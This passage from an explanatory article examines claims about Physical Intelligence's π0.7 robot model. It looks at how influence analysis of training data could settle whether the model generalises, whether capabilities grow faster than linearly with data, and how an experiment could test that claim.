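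For factual questions, such as the height of a mountain, the influential documents often contained the answer and differed from one question to the next. For simple mathematical problems, the same documents tended to influence many problems of the same type, often because they explained or demonstrated a method. A page with a formula for the slope of a line, for example, could help with any slope problem. The most influential documents for these problems usually did not contain the answer.

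A similar analysis of π0.7 could help settle the argument about the air fryer. If the clip of the Franka arm and the bottle influenced the robot's movements far more than any other recording, the model would seem to depend on that one close match. The company's explanation would be more convincing if hundreds of recordings of drawers, ovens and vegetables each contributed a little.

The method produces estimates rather than exact measurements, and Ruis and colleagues examined only a small sample of the training data. To apply it to a robot, researchers would also have to choose which of the thousands of commands in a run to explain. The recordings that influenced how the robot gripped the handle might have had little effect on whether it opened the fryer first.

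Physical Intelligence has published only the results of a search for similar episodes. Such a search finds recordings that a person would consider relevant. It cannot show whether the model used them, and it may miss useful recordings of something that looks quite different, such as a filing cabinet. The company relies on the comparison with language models most for the claim that its model reuses general methods, which is where the comparison is weakest. Language researchers have some evidence of such reuse, whereas the company infers it from how little the closest recordings resemble the test.

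### Whether abilities grow "more than linearly" with data

Levine also told TechCrunch that once a model can remix skills, "the capabilities are going up more than linearly with the amount of data". He said researchers had already observed this in language and vision.

To test the claim, someone would have to define "capabilities". A success rate is a poor measure because it can't exceed 100%. A better one is the number of new tasks that a robot can do with a certain reliability, such as eight successes in ten attempts. The relationship with the amount of data could then take this form:

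```
N = c × D^b
```

`N` is the number of new tasks, `D` is the amount of data and `c` is a constant. The number of new tasks grows in proportion to the data if `b` is 1, and faster than that if `b` is greater than 1. For example, if a robot can do 100 new tasks after training on 10,000 hours of data and 300 after 20,000 hours, `b` is about 1.6.

If a model recombines skills, there is good reason to expect the number of tasks it can do to grow faster than its training data. Ten actions and ten objects make 100 possible tasks, while 20 actions and 20 objects make 400. If the model needs a fixed amount of data for each action and each object, doubling the data quadruples the number of tasks. But if it needs recordings of a fixed share of the combinations, the data must quadruple too, and the number of tasks grows only linearly with the data.

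Longer tasks increase both the possible gains from recombination and the training data that may be needed to learn it. The number of composite tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps, as *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points out. With ten skills, there are 100 sequences of two steps and 1,000 of three, if every order makes sense. However, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues found that when small language models could not write out their reasoning, the data needed to train them also grew exponentially with the number of steps.

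Levine's claim holds if the number of tasks grows faster than the data required to learn them. If adding a third step multiplies the number of tasks by ten and the required data by four, the number of tasks grows more than linearly with data. If it multiplies the required data by 20 instead, growth is less than linear. If "capabilities" means the number of steps a model can combine, however, Yao and colleagues' result implies that each extra step requires more data than the last, which is the opposite of what Levine describes.

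The π0.7 paper does not show whether performance on new tasks improves faster and faster as training data grows. One chart shows performance at four data sizes, but only for folding laundry, which the model had trained on. The other shows performance on new tasks, but only for the full dataset and two versions that each leave out a fifth of the robot data. These cover only two amounts of data, which is too few to tell whether the rate of improvement changes.

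The scores in that chart would also be hard to interpret. Going from 80% of the robot data to all of it is an increase of a quarter, so the success rate would have to rise by more than a quarter for the gain to be more than proportional. If the model trained on 80% of the data succeeded in 60% of attempts, the model trained on all of it would have to succeed in more than 75%. If the first model already succeeded in 80%, even a perfect score would only be a proportional rise.

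The amount of data may also be the wrong measure, since the most varied fifth of the recordings mattered much more than a random fifth. A hundred hours with unfamiliar appliances might add much more than another thousand hours of laundry folding. The number of new tasks the model can do could rise steeply with the number of different actions and objects in the data, even if it did not rise steeply with hours.

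Comparing π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 doesn't provide the missing curve either, because the company changed the prompt and other parts of the system along with the data.

Physical Intelligence could test the claim by training the same model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of its data, with a similar mix of tasks in each. It would first draw 100 test tasks at random from a large grid of actions and objects, and keep them out of all four training sets. After training, it would count how many of the tasks each version could do. With ten attempts per task at two minutes each, the test would take about 133 hours of robot time. If the counts were 2, 5, 14 and 40, the number of tasks would have more than doubled with each doubling of the data. If they were 10, 18, 29 and 40, the robot would still have gained abilities steadily, but the number of tasks would have less than doubled each time.
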